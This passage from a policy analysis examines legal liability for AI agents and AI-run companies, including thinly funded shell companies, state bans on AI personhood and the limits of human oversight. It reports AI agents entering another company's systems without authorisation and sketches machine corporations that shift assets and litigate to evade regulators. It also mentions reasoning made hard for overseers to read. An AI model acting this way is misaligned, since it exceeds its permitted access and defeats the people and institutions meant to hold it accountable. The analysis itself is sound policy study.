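One objection is that the companies may bring little business to Argentina. An agent can run on a server anywhere, so a non-human corporation might exist in Argentina only as an entry in a Buenos Aires register, while its customers and any victims live in other countries. LoPucki's warning about algorithmic entities also applies more strongly to Argentina than to Delaware, because the Argentine form would not need a human owner who might refuse to go along with a crime. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns against recognising AI systems as legal persons at all.

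Unlimited liability would answer part of the objection, but it would also make Milei's offer less attractive. A founder who can form an ordinary company, risk only the company's assets and quietly let an agent make the decisions has little reason to choose a form that puts personal assets at risk. The founders most likely to choose it are therefore those with no personal assets to lose.

### Who would still owe the money?

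If Parts AIC were an Argentine non-human corporation, the supplier would again take the company's $300,000 first. Assuming the promoter's liability continues after registration, the supplier could then pursue the promoter for the missing $100,000 without proving that the promoter knew about the lie. In Delaware, the supplier would have to prove something about the member's conduct or persuade a court to enforce the duty to add capital.

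Delaware's proposal has the advantage of requiring money in the company from the start. That money may still be there if the owner disappears or goes bankrupt, whereas under a promoter's unlimited liability, creditors can recover only what the promoter has left and a court can find. But a $100,000 minimum would cover only one-twentieth of the $2 million owed to the trading company's creditors. To recover the rest, they would need an owner who was both liable and solvent, and neither proposal requires the owner or promoter to carry insurance.

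## How can responsibility be shifted from people to an artificial entity?

People can shift the cost of an AI agent's conduct away from themselves in several ways, most of them much older than AI. They can blame the AI, put the activity in a thinly funded company, split it among many companies, or move money between companies when claims arrive. They can also arrange things so that no human had the knowledge or intent that a claim requires. A company with little money and no insurance leaves its victims unpaid and gives its owner less reason to prevent harm.

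### Blaming the AI

Air Canada lost its case after in effect blaming its chatbot. California has barred that argument since 1 January 2026 under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Nobody seems to have won a case with this defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no examples of it succeeding. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) called it theoretical, apparently unused in California and unlikely to work. The bill's author calls the bill "a simple but powerful guardrail" in the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), but its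 power depends on the defences it leaves open.

The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that California's AB 316 might exclude all evidence of how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 316*, 2025). Defendants can still use any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or whether the harm was foreseeable, and show that somebody else was partly at fault. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim.

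The amendment leaves defendants an argument close to the one the statute bars. An earlier Assembly analysis predicted that defendants would say an autonomous AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The final text expressly lets them present evidence of unforeseeability. If a shopkeeper's AI agent invents a safety certificate for a heater, the shopkeeper cannot avoid liability by saying that the agent did it alone, but can still argue that no reasonable person would have expected it. A jury that agreed would probably reject a negligence claim. The statute may matter more where the shopkeeper was plainly careless but argues that the agent's independent decision broke the chain of causation, as a stranger's crime sometimes does.

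AI companies have also used defences that AB 316 does not address. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describes a wrongful-death suit in Florida against the chatbot company Character.AI. The company argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability law did not apply because it supplied a service. In May 2025, the judge accepted neither argument. OpenAI, facing a similar suit, also made a free speech defence. It added that it offers ChatGPT "as is" and that the user had got around its safeguards.

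A suit filed in California on 29 September 2026 may show how much AB 316 adds. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer-access law in July, when its agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), LASST wants an order against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If OpenAI argued that the agents had acted alone, LASST could cite AB 316. But the statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI could reply that the harm was to Hugging Face.

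### A company with too little to lose

AB 316 also does not address defendants who accept responsibility but cannot pay. Suppose an AI agent schedules deliveries of industrial chemicals, and each year there is a 1% chance that it causes an accident with $100 million of harm, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. Having engineers check the riskier routes would cost $200,000 a year and halve the chance of an accident. This would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year, leaving the public $300,000 a year better off.

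An owner who had to pay for the whole accident would buy the precaution. Suppose instead that the owner puts the business in a company with $2 million and no insurance. An accident would then cost the owner only that $2 million, so the expected loss is $20,000 a year. The precaution would reduce that loss by $10,000 but cost $200,000, so the owner has no financial reason to buy it.

The owner can reduce the expected loss further by dividing the deliveries and the capital equally among ten companies. The total chance of an accident is still about 1%, but an accident now bankrupts only the company that caused it, which has $200,000.

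| Arrangement | Owner's expected yearly loss | Yearly saving to the owner from the $200,000 precaution | Paid to victims after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner pays for all harm | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $100 million |
| One company with $2 million | $20,000 | $10,000 | $2 million |
| Ten companies with $200,000 each | $2,000 | $1,000 | $200,000 |

The precaution lowers a single company's chance of losing the money it has at stake by half a percentage point, so it is worth buying only if the company has more than $40 million at stake. Compulsory insurance could also make the precaution worth buying. An insurer covering the full $100 million would charge at least $1 million a year, and could offer a discount of about $500,000 to a company that took the precaution.

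The example leaves out some reasons the owner has to be careful. A profitable business is worth more than the cash it holds, and the owner would lose that extra value too. The owner may also fear prosecution or not want to hurt anyone. Banks and large suppliers can protect themselves by demanding a personal guarantee from the owner, but people who live beside the road have no chance to negotiate before the accident.

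None of this arithmetic depends on AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would give the human owners of AI-run companies the same limited liability as other owners, on the grounds that such companies most resemble corporations and LLCs. It cites a standard economic argument that investors with limited losses need to spend less on protecting their positions. That is a real saving when the spending would protect only the investors' own money, but in the chemicals example it would also have protected the public.

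### Many companies, one model

Splitting a business used to be expensive because ten active companies needed more managers, accounts and staff than one. In *Personhood for AI Entities* (posted in November 2026 and summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines what happens when those costs nearly disappear. Zucca treats legal personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks when owners and developers would still take an efficient amount of care.

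Owners who can create entities almost for free can divide an activity among many thinly funded ones. This makes a minimum-capital rule for each company, like the one in Delaware's draft, much less effective. If the minimum were $200,000, all ten chemical companies would comply, and the victims of an accident would still recover only $200,000, however large the whole business was.

Zucca also points out that many of these companies would run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm at all of them at once. This undermines insurance, which works by pooling risks that are mostly independent. Suppose 1,000 companies with different owners each have a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 million of harm, and each pays an insurer $1 million a year. If the accidents are independent, there are about ten a year, and the $1 billion in premiums roughly covers them. If one shared defect causes all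 the accidents, there are none in 99 years out of 100, and $100 billion in claims in the remaining year. Claims still average $1 billion a year, but an insurer that had paid out its profits in the years without accidents could not pay the $100 billion.

A shared defect reduces what an owner gains by splitting a business, since all ten chemical companies could fail together and the owner would lose the full $2 million. But the owner usually has to rely on the developer to repair the model, and Zucca argues that under current liability rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm that defects in the model cause.

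Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. A lender that sold every loan would have little reason to check whether the borrowers could repay, so regulators make it keep at least 5% of the risk. The AI developer is in the lender's position, but the victims who hold the risk never agreed to a price for it. Zucca's analysis implies that the developer would take efficient care only if it bore nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay. If ten companies could together pay $2 million of a $100 million loss, a 5% share of the rest would be $4.9 million, but the developer should bear close to $98 million. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it should bear the full harm.

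Requiring developers to hold capital would help only if the rule were well designed. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5% standard, which requires an insurer to be able to survive all but the worst year in 200. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of a $100 million loss. It must hold capital against that loss, because 1% is more than 0.5%. If it spends $200,000 to halve the chance, it can meet the standard without holding any capital against the loss. The rule gives the developer a strong reason to halve the risk but no reason to reduce it further, although the remaining risk still costs the public an average of $500,000 a year.

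Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could work if the law added up liability across companies under common control, made developers pay for defects and hold capital to do so, and judged capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. In the chemicals example, combining the ten companies would only restore the owner's expected loss to $20,000, so most of the improvement would have to come from the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already makes software manufacturers pay for some injuries without proof of fault, but does not make them hold capital.

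The severity of the shared-defect problem depends on how a model fails. A faulty update could affect every company using the model at once. Ordinary insurance could handle an error that appears only after a strange instruction, since it might affect one company in a thousand.

### Companies that copy themselves

Zucca's owners are still people who might be sued. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) warns about "machine corporations", or M-corps, which are companies run entirely by AI. Such a company may have no person who could be sued. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

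Markovic describes a scenario in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises DAOs, and do business in the United States or the EU. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets the regulators could reach to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold them. This resembles what computer security researchers call a Sybil attack, in which one actor uses many false identities, except that each identity would be a real company with the right to sue.

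Courts can usually reverse a transfer that a company made to cheat its creditors, or one it made for too little in return while insolvent, but somebody has to trace the money and bring the case. If an M-corp moved $2 million to ten sister companies and each foreign lawsuit cost $60,000, suing all ten would cost $600,000 and recover up to $2 million. If the M-corp had split the money evenly among forty, each would hold $50,000, and no single lawsuit would be worth bringing. Creditors would then need one court with power over the whole group.

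Hoel and Aguirre argue, as LoPucki does, that criminal law deters a company without people less, since the worst it faces is a fine or dissolution. Suppose a fraud would earn $3 million and carries a 20% chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $2 million, so an M-corp that considers only money would go ahead. A human manager would also have to consider prison. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concludes from the same problem that every AI action must lead back to legal persons and ultimately to humans.

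The argument about prison is convincing for fraud and theft, because managers do go to prison for them. It is weaker for the many regulatory breaches that already lead only to a fine on the company. It also assumes that no human told the M-corp to commit the crime, since anyone who did could be prosecuted in the usual way.

The corporate form may give governments some control. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) observes that states create corporations and can dissolve them, including any run by AI. In the scenario, however, the power to dissolve the M-corps belongs to the Marshall Islands, and dissolving one would leave the others in business. Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another.

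In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel argues that an AI running a company would in effect inherit the rights that companies have gained over several centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. An M-corp could then campaign against the laws meant to control it. Human-run companies do this too, but their political spending at least reflects some person's wishes.

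The M-corp scenario is a prediction, and no court or regulator is known to have faced such a group. Andon Market's trouble with its own attendance policy suggests that at least one agent in 2026 could not have run thousands of companies through coordinated litigation. Company law cannot safely rely on that limitation, though, because agents are improving quickly and people could direct the legal strategy while the agents ran the businesses.

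### Intent that nobody can prove

Some legal claims and most serious crimes depend on what somebody knew or intended. *AI accountability from the outside in* finds that corporate liability law can broadly be adapted to AI. The law is harder to apply where a claimant must identify a particular person's fault, or prove knowledge or intent, because an AI system may cause harm that no human at the company knew about or intended.

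The Hugging Face intrusion raises this problem even though the developer, OpenAI, is famous and can pay damages. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely targets people who intentionally access a computer without permission. OpenAI's agents entered the systems, but that does not show that anyone at OpenAI intended them to. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may not make clear who is liable.

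At a Senate hearing in September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a simpler principle, "if you break it, you pay for it". Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Civil liability without proof of intent is common, and owners of dangerous animals have long faced it. But punishing developers for a crime they did not intend would be a much larger step.

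An M-corp has no employees whose intentions a prosecutor could attribute to the company. Markovic reports Hoel and Aguirre's concern that the nearest equivalent to those intentions would be in the AI's reasoning logs, which could run to millions or billions of documents. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to read a million documents at one minute each. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read.

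Logs could also make prosecutions easier. Human managers rarely write down why they are about to mislead a supplier, but an agent might, and investigators could use AI to search its logs for the explanation. Deciding what that explanation proves is harder than finding it. Anthropic withdrew its confident statements about what its models had believed during their intrusions because it had relied on what the models wrote, and a court could make the same mistake.

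Delaware's presumption about what an AIC knows would avoid some of this, but it does not apply to the owner. An owner who never reads the logs may be safer from liability than one who does, unless the law treats not reading them as a fault.

### Shell companies and the corporate veil

People already use empty companies to avoid paying for harm, but courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay the company's debts. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) notes that courts can do this when someone has used a company to commit fraud or injustice. If the chemicals owner had emptied the company after an accident, or had mixed its money with personal savings, a court could well make the owner pay. This would still be true if an AI managed the company, and the AI's records might supply the evidence.

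Courts are much less reliable at holding an owner personally liable who has followed the rules but kept the company poor. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York owner had divided a taxi fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court refused to hold him personally liable to an injured pedestrian on those facts alone, and left it to the legislature to raise the minimum. The chemicals owner could cite that case today. The objection that shell companies are nothing new is correct, but they rely on a weakness that the law has tolerated for decades, and AI could make it cheaper to exploit.

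Most shell companies do little except hold assets or hide their owners, but copies of an AI agent could run thousands of them as active businesses, taking customers' orders and causing accidents in each. *From Slaves to Synths* warns that giving AI systems personhood would let people hide behind "synthetic fronts", and adds that AI can take part in commerce without personhood.

Piercing the veil also requires a person behind the company. If the profits go to a human, a court can trace them and ask what that person did. If the profits stay inside the companies, creditors can seize them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) builds on this second possibility by proposing an "A-corp", a registered company through which AI agents would hold the money and computing power they need, so that courts could confiscate them. This would be better than anonymous copies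 that pay for their servers from a cryptocurrency wallet, but it would not be enough for the victims of the chemical accident. Even if a court seized everything the ten companies owned, it would collect $2 million towards $100 million of harm.

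## Which acts should only a human be allowed to perform or approve?

Several American legislatures have tried to keep people responsible for what AI does by denying AI systems any legal status. Lawmakers in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. None of the four laws would have stopped the trading company, because an agent can run a company without being a legal person. A bill in Ohio and two in Missouri would also have barred AI systems from managing companies.

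### Four laws against AI personhood

Idaho's law, the oldest, came mostly from worries about animals and nature. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI "shall not be granted personhood", but the ban does not affect companies and other entities that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes reasons Nichols has since given that are more relevant to AI agents, including protecting "individual accountability" and avoiding confusion in courts and contracts.

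North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) defines "person" in state statutes to include organisations but not AI. Because this is only a definition, a later statute could still explicitly give AI systems rights. Liebman notes that before legislators amended it, the bill would have prohibited personhood for both AI and corporations.

Utah's law, in force since May 2024, is the strictest. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars any court, legislature or rule-making agency from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, or in ten other categories that include weather and astronomical objects. It defines personhood to include the rights and duties of companies as well as individuals, so it rules out even a limited, company-like status for AI. The ban on the legislature has little force, since a later legislature can repeal it. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has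 sued over the law, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional.

Tennessee followed in April 2026, after a 93–2 vote in its House, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The state's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the word "person". In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors mentioned companies that had experimented with AI chief executives. But this definition does not settle who may manage a company, and another Tennessee statute still lets a smart contract manage one type of LLC.

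AI systems already lacked legal personhood in these states, so the laws had little immediate effect. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood in a future case.

### Ohio's and Missouri's bills

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, and any such appointment would have no legal effect. AI systems could not own property, and any property associated with one would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". The owner or user who directed the system would be responsible for any harm it caused, and an owner who failed to supervise it might be negligent.

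Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's proposed ban on AI personhood, wants to rule out "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). California's AB 316 already rules out that defence without addressing personhood or sentience.

The bill's wording leaves two gaps. It doesn't rank the firms that developed, deployed and operated an agent, so if the agent earned $1 million, all three could claim the money. An "owner" can also be a company, so in the trading example, the owner responsible for $2 million of harm might be the company with $30,000.

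Under Ohio's H.B. 469, a court could hold a parent company or key stakeholder liable if someone had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying for damage, used a corporate structure to deflect liability, or controlled the AI's risk decisions while hiding behind layers of companies. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) treats this list as exhaustive, so the section limits claims as well as allowing them. It would still help the victims of the chemical accident if they could prove that the owner had split the business into ten companies to avoid paying them, whereas the pedestrian in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* had no such statute to rely on.

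The record for Ohio's *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025 and no vote. The trade group TechNet opposed the bill. It will lapse at the end of December 2026 unless the legislature passes it.

Missouri's *House Bill No. 1769* was almost identical at first, with the same bans and the same three grounds for holding a parent company liable. A committee then merged it with a companion bill, HB 1746. The resulting *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769* keeps the bans on owning property and holding office but drops the provisions on parent companies. Although the bill was meant to keep people responsible, the substitute also includes a safe harbour for developers and deployers. Those that proved "proper oversight" by following a risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, would face no punitive damages or criminal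 liability, even for gross negligence.

Nobody spoke against the original bill at its committee hearing. The last action BillTrack50 lists for HB 1746 is a 9–0 vote in favour on 30 March 2026. Both bills died when the legislature adjourned in May. Ungovr, which tracks state law, attributes this to the Trump administration's pressure on states to leave AI regulation to the federal government, and to fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband money.

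### Access to institutions

The best-known argument for these bans concerns access to institutions more than compensation. In a June 2026 *Financial Times* column, summarised by AI Directory, Yuval Noah Harari argued that legal personhood would give AI systems broad access to the economy and politics. They could use their own assets to hire people and use lawsuits to put pressure on critics. Harari was responding to Argentina's plan for non-human corporations. He imagined such companies becoming the most successful in the world and lobbying politicians while "there is no human behind" (quoted in Brakel, 2026, *Should AIs be people too?*). At Davos earlier that year, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, Harari compared AI systems to millions of immigrants with doubtful political loyalties and asked whether countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons.

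Brakel, writing for the Future of Life Institute, adds that AI systems can be copied overnight into thousands of versions with the same interests. A right that is harmless when one river or company holds it may be harmful when thousands of these copies hold it. Brakel also doubts that fining an AI system or threatening to switch it off would work as a punishment.

Harari's argument depends on a contrast with today's companies, which humans supposedly supervise. Brakel likewise writes that an identifiable human director stands behind every corporate decision. That is often untrue. LoPucki, for example, describes nominee directors who each serve 4,000 companies. If Bayern is right about memberless companies, an agent can already get most of the access that Harari fears, because the bank account, the lawsuit and the donation would all be in a company's name. Harari has identified a serious danger,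 but a ban on AI personhood would remove only one way for it to arise.

Hoel and Aguirre's rule deals with the danger more directly by requiring every company to have an identifiable human with real control. A registry can identify a human fairly easily by checking a passport, but "real control" needs a definition. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) defines a person in control as someone who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, and who has something to lose by not doing so.

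LoPucki's busiest nominees fail the first condition of this test because they have too little time per company to detect any problems. Someone who reads an agent's records every week but lacks the password to switch it off can detect problems but not stop them. A stranger paid $50 to lend a name fails the last condition if they have no savings and face no penalty. McKee would make a named person responsible for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. One person could therefore answer for a purchasing budget without approving every order made under it.

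### Sorting the acts

McKee's proposal leaves open which decisions are consequential. Four criteria follow from the problems that AI-run companies create:

- **The act is hard to reverse.** Approval beforehand is worth more when a court cannot repair the damage later.
- **It creates a new legal entity.** One careless approval could then lead to many more acts, each in the name of a company with its own limited liability.
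- **It gives the AI independent resources.** An agent with money of its own can keep running after its users want it to stop.
- **It hides who acted.** Victims need somebody to sue, and investigators need somebody to question.

The table applies these criteria to eight acts. The ratings are this report's own analysis, not a summary of any law or proposal, and reasonable people could disagree with several of them.

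| Act | Hard to reverse | New entity | Independent resources | Hides who acted | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding title | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only humans and recognised entities may own property |
| Registering a business | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | A human approves each registration |
| Serving as director | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Only a human may serve |
| Opening a bank account | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | A human opens it and sets spending limits |
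| Hiring | Partly | No | Partly | No | A human approves each contract |
| Suing | Partly | No | Partly | No | A human signs each claim |
| Making a political donation | Yes | No | No | Yes | A named human approves each donation |
| Making a routine purchase | No | No | No | No | A human sets a budget in advance |

Registering a business is the clearest example of an act that only a human should be allowed to perform or approve. It happens rarely, an official already processes the application, and the registered business can own property, borrow money and form other companies. A founder could spend an hour on the approval without slowing the business much.

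Political donations are different because they spend an agent's money instead of adding to it. But nobody can undo the advertisements they pay for after an election, and a donation made through a company may hide who wanted it made, or the fact that no person did.

These criteria alone would not require a human for hiring, since the contract names the employer and either side can usually end it. There is still reason to involve a human, because the worker may have left another job to take this one. Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff itself for much the same reason.

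Legislators could copy a rule that already exists for lawsuits. In American federal courts, a lawyer must sign each filing, or the party must if they have no lawyer, and the court can punish someone who signs a baseless one. This requirement matters more when an AI agent can draft 5,000 complaints in a day.

Routine purchases should be exempt from human approval because there are so many of them. If an agent makes 200 purchases a week and each approval takes three minutes, approving them all would take ten hours a week. Approving five registrations, accounts or donations a year, at two hours each, would take ten hours a year. The exemption should depend on what the agent buys, however. A candle shop's agent should still need approval to buy 40 tonnes of chlorine.

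AI Frontiers, which opposes broad bans, suggests that legislators could instead bar AI systems from voting, bank accounts or the stock market. Both its list and the table include bank accounts, and both restrict particular acts without settling what an AI system is.

Reserving an act for humans works only if the act takes effect through someone else's recognition, as registering a company or opening a bank account does. An agent doesn't need anyone to recognize the act when it publishes a malicious software package or sends a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet, and declaring the act void would not remove the package or return the money. Acts like these need technical limits, and liability afterwards.

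### Three designs

Legislators could reserve acts for humans in at least three ways. They could ban AI systems from holding title to property, require every company to have a human officer, or require a human to approve each act of a certain kind. These rules would work differently in the case of the trading company.

Banning AI agents from owning property would have changed nothing, because the company, not the agent, owned the $30,000. The ban would matter only if an agent kept its earnings in its own wallet, and even then existing law already treats the money as someone else's. A statute might still help by specifying the owner, if it ranked the possible owners more clearly than Ohio's bill does.

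If the law had required a human officer, one of the three founders would have had to take the job. Creditors would know whom to question, and a court could ask why that person let an agent promise delivery dates without stock records. Many countries have a version of this rule for some types of company, but it works badly if one person can hold thousands of posts. India limits a person to 20 directorships at once. Someone who held 20 and worked 2,000 hours a year could give each company 100 hours, compared with half an hour for the busiest nominees.

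Human approval of each act would have come earlier. A founder would have had to approve the company's formation and its accounts before the agent could take any deposits, and might also have had to approve any borrowing above a set limit. A founder who saw a request for $500,000 of credit might have asked where the customers were, or might have approved it without question.

Creditors would go unpaid under all of these designs unless the human also owed something. Making an officer liable for the full $2 million would be a mistake, because only people without savings would take the job. Fining officers who approve something without checking it, and banning them from managing other companies, would meet McKee's last condition, and a solvent person might accept that risk. Compulsory insurance would have to cover the rest of what the creditors are owed.

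A sensible combination would treat the ban on title as a background rule, require every company to have a human officer, and require individual approval only for the few acts that meet several of the criteria. This would take less human time than approving every act, and the officer would have to do more than serve in name only.

### Software behind an ordinary company

AI Frontiers points out that the existing laws do not address whether AI agents, which are not legal persons, may run corporations, so someone might be able to set up a company that agents run. Liebman cites an earlier article by Linda Halsey, who argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the legal status of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI. One could equally conclude that Idaho should keep the ban and add a rule about who may run a corporation.

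Ohio's ban on AI officers would close part of this gap, but it depends heavily on titles. Luna chose Andon Market's stock and prices without holding any office. A company could appoint a human manager who signed whatever the agent recommended, or adopt an operating agreement that deferred to the software and named no manager. A court might call either arrangement a "similar role", which the bill also prohibits, but the bill sets no fine for attempting it. A rule requiring a human officer with real control would be harder to evade, because the company would have to show that a human exercises that control, not merely that the software has no title.

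### Suppliers who dealt in good faith

If the law makes an act void, the loss may fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose a supplier sells $400,000 of sensors to a company whose appointment of an AI manager is void, and then the price collapses. The company might try to escape the contract by arguing that nobody with authority placed the order. It would probably fail, since Ohio's bill would void only the appointment, and UETA treats an order from a firm's software as the firm's own. But the supplier might need a lawsuit to establish this.

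Voiding a company is more complicated. If a court decided that the trading company had never existed because no human had approved it, the founders might lose their limited liability and owe the $2 million themselves. That would help the company's creditors if the founders were rich. If the founders were poor, the creditors could recover less, because the $30,000 would belong to the founders, whose other creditors could claim a share.

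Legislators can avoid most of this by letting outsiders rely on the act and punishing the people who broke the rule. British law treats human directors similarly: their acts remain valid even if someone later finds a defect in their appointment. For registrations, it's better to check for a human before registering the company than to cancel the registration after the company has customers.

### Companies formed elsewhere

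Delaware and Ohio could have opposing rules. Delaware's draft requires an AIC's manager to be an AI agent. Under Ohio's bill, the appointment of that manager would be void "within any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", which includes one from Delaware. If an AIC sold sensors in Ohio, a judge there would have to choose between Ohio's wording and the internal affairs doctrine, under which Delaware's law would apply. The bill does not mention the doctrine, and many judges would probably follow the doctrine.

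Banning AI systems from holding title would be no better, since the foreign company would hold the title. Requiring a human to approve each act has an advantage here, because a state can apply the rule to local acts instead of to the company's internal structure. Ohio could bar any company from buying land in the state, opening an account at an Ohio bank or donating to an Ohio candidate unless a named human had approved the act. This would work for land, shops and elections, but it would not protect a French customer who paid a deposit through a website.

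### Bans with no end date

Some opponents of the personhood bans accept that companies should not be able to blame their software, but object to legislatures deciding what AI is. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, complains that none of the laws expires or provides for scientific review. Rost concedes that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But in a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Claggett, by contrast, expects AI to be "forever and always" non-sentient, according to AI Frontiers, and has given the religious reason that only humans bear God's image.

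Rost proposes that the ban expire after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that a review be mandatory if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Legislatures can repeal any of these statutes by an ordinary vote, so "permanent" is too strong a word, but Rost has a point about inertia. In 1996, Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using money to promote gun control. The law did not prohibit research on gun violence, but funding for that research then fell by 96%.

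Liebman's criticism is about the concept of a person. On the dominant theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, so ships and towns can qualify. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, described personhood as being human, "and that's it", but the state continued to recognise companies as persons. Liebman, who directs an animal law programme, is mainly concerned about how such laws affect animals and nature. Liebman also describes a rival theory that treats personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties. That theory suits the act-by-act approach quite well, because a legislature can withhold the power to register a company without deciding anything else.

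A law can reserve acts for humans without declaring whether AI is sentient. Companies can own property although they are not conscious. British law bars children under 16 from being company directors, and nobody takes this as a judgment on their moral worth. Ohio could delete the word "nonsentient" from its bill and keep every provision on officers, assets and harm. It could also add Rost's ten-year limit, which would make legislators check whether the human officers had played any active role.

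## Does a human in the loop really control what an AI agent does?

A rule that reserves an act for humans protects nobody if the human approves whatever appears on the screen. Suppose the trading company's agent asks one of the founders to approve $500,000 of credit from a supplier of electronic components. The founder needs time to read the request and information from a source other than the agent, such as the customers' own orders. The founder must also be competent enough to see that orders for 200 sensors don't justify buying 10,000.

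The approver must also have the authority to refuse, and must not be penalized for using it. An employee who loses a bonus whenever a refused deal would have made money will learn to approve deals. McKee would make approvers face consequences for careless approvals, but that will not improve the judgment of someone who has eight seconds to decide and no records to check.

### What Article 14 requires

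Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight, covers some of these conditions. It applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not cover the trading agent, and its requirements take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to override or reverse the output and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Providers must enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

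Article 14 mentions competence, training and authority only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two people with those qualities must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that Article 26(2) requires deployers of any high-risk system to choose overseers with the same qualities.

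| What the person needs | What Articles 14 and 26(2) provide |
|---|---|
| Time | No specific rule |
| Information | The overseer can monitor the system, learn its limits and interpret its output |
| Competence | The deployer must choose someone competent and trained |
| Authority to refuse | The overseer can disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system |
| No penalty for refusing | No specific rule |

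A court could decide that oversight isn't effective without enough time. But a deployer that allowed eight seconds per job application could reply that its overseer had training, authority and a stop button. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. The provider has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, while the deployer usually decides how much time they have for each case. Awareness may not help much, since people can know about a bias and still have it.

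### Reviewing an AI system's advice

Doubts about human oversight are older than the AI Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed research on how people use algorithms in government and elsewhere. Most of it suggested that people could not reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors and biases. Green also argued that oversight policies do harm when they fail, because they make officials feel safe adopting a flawed algorithm and make the vendors who sold it less accountable.

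Three years later, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. Humans working with AI did better than humans alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). Adding AI helped when the human was the stronger partner, but adding a human made the results worse when the AI was stronger.

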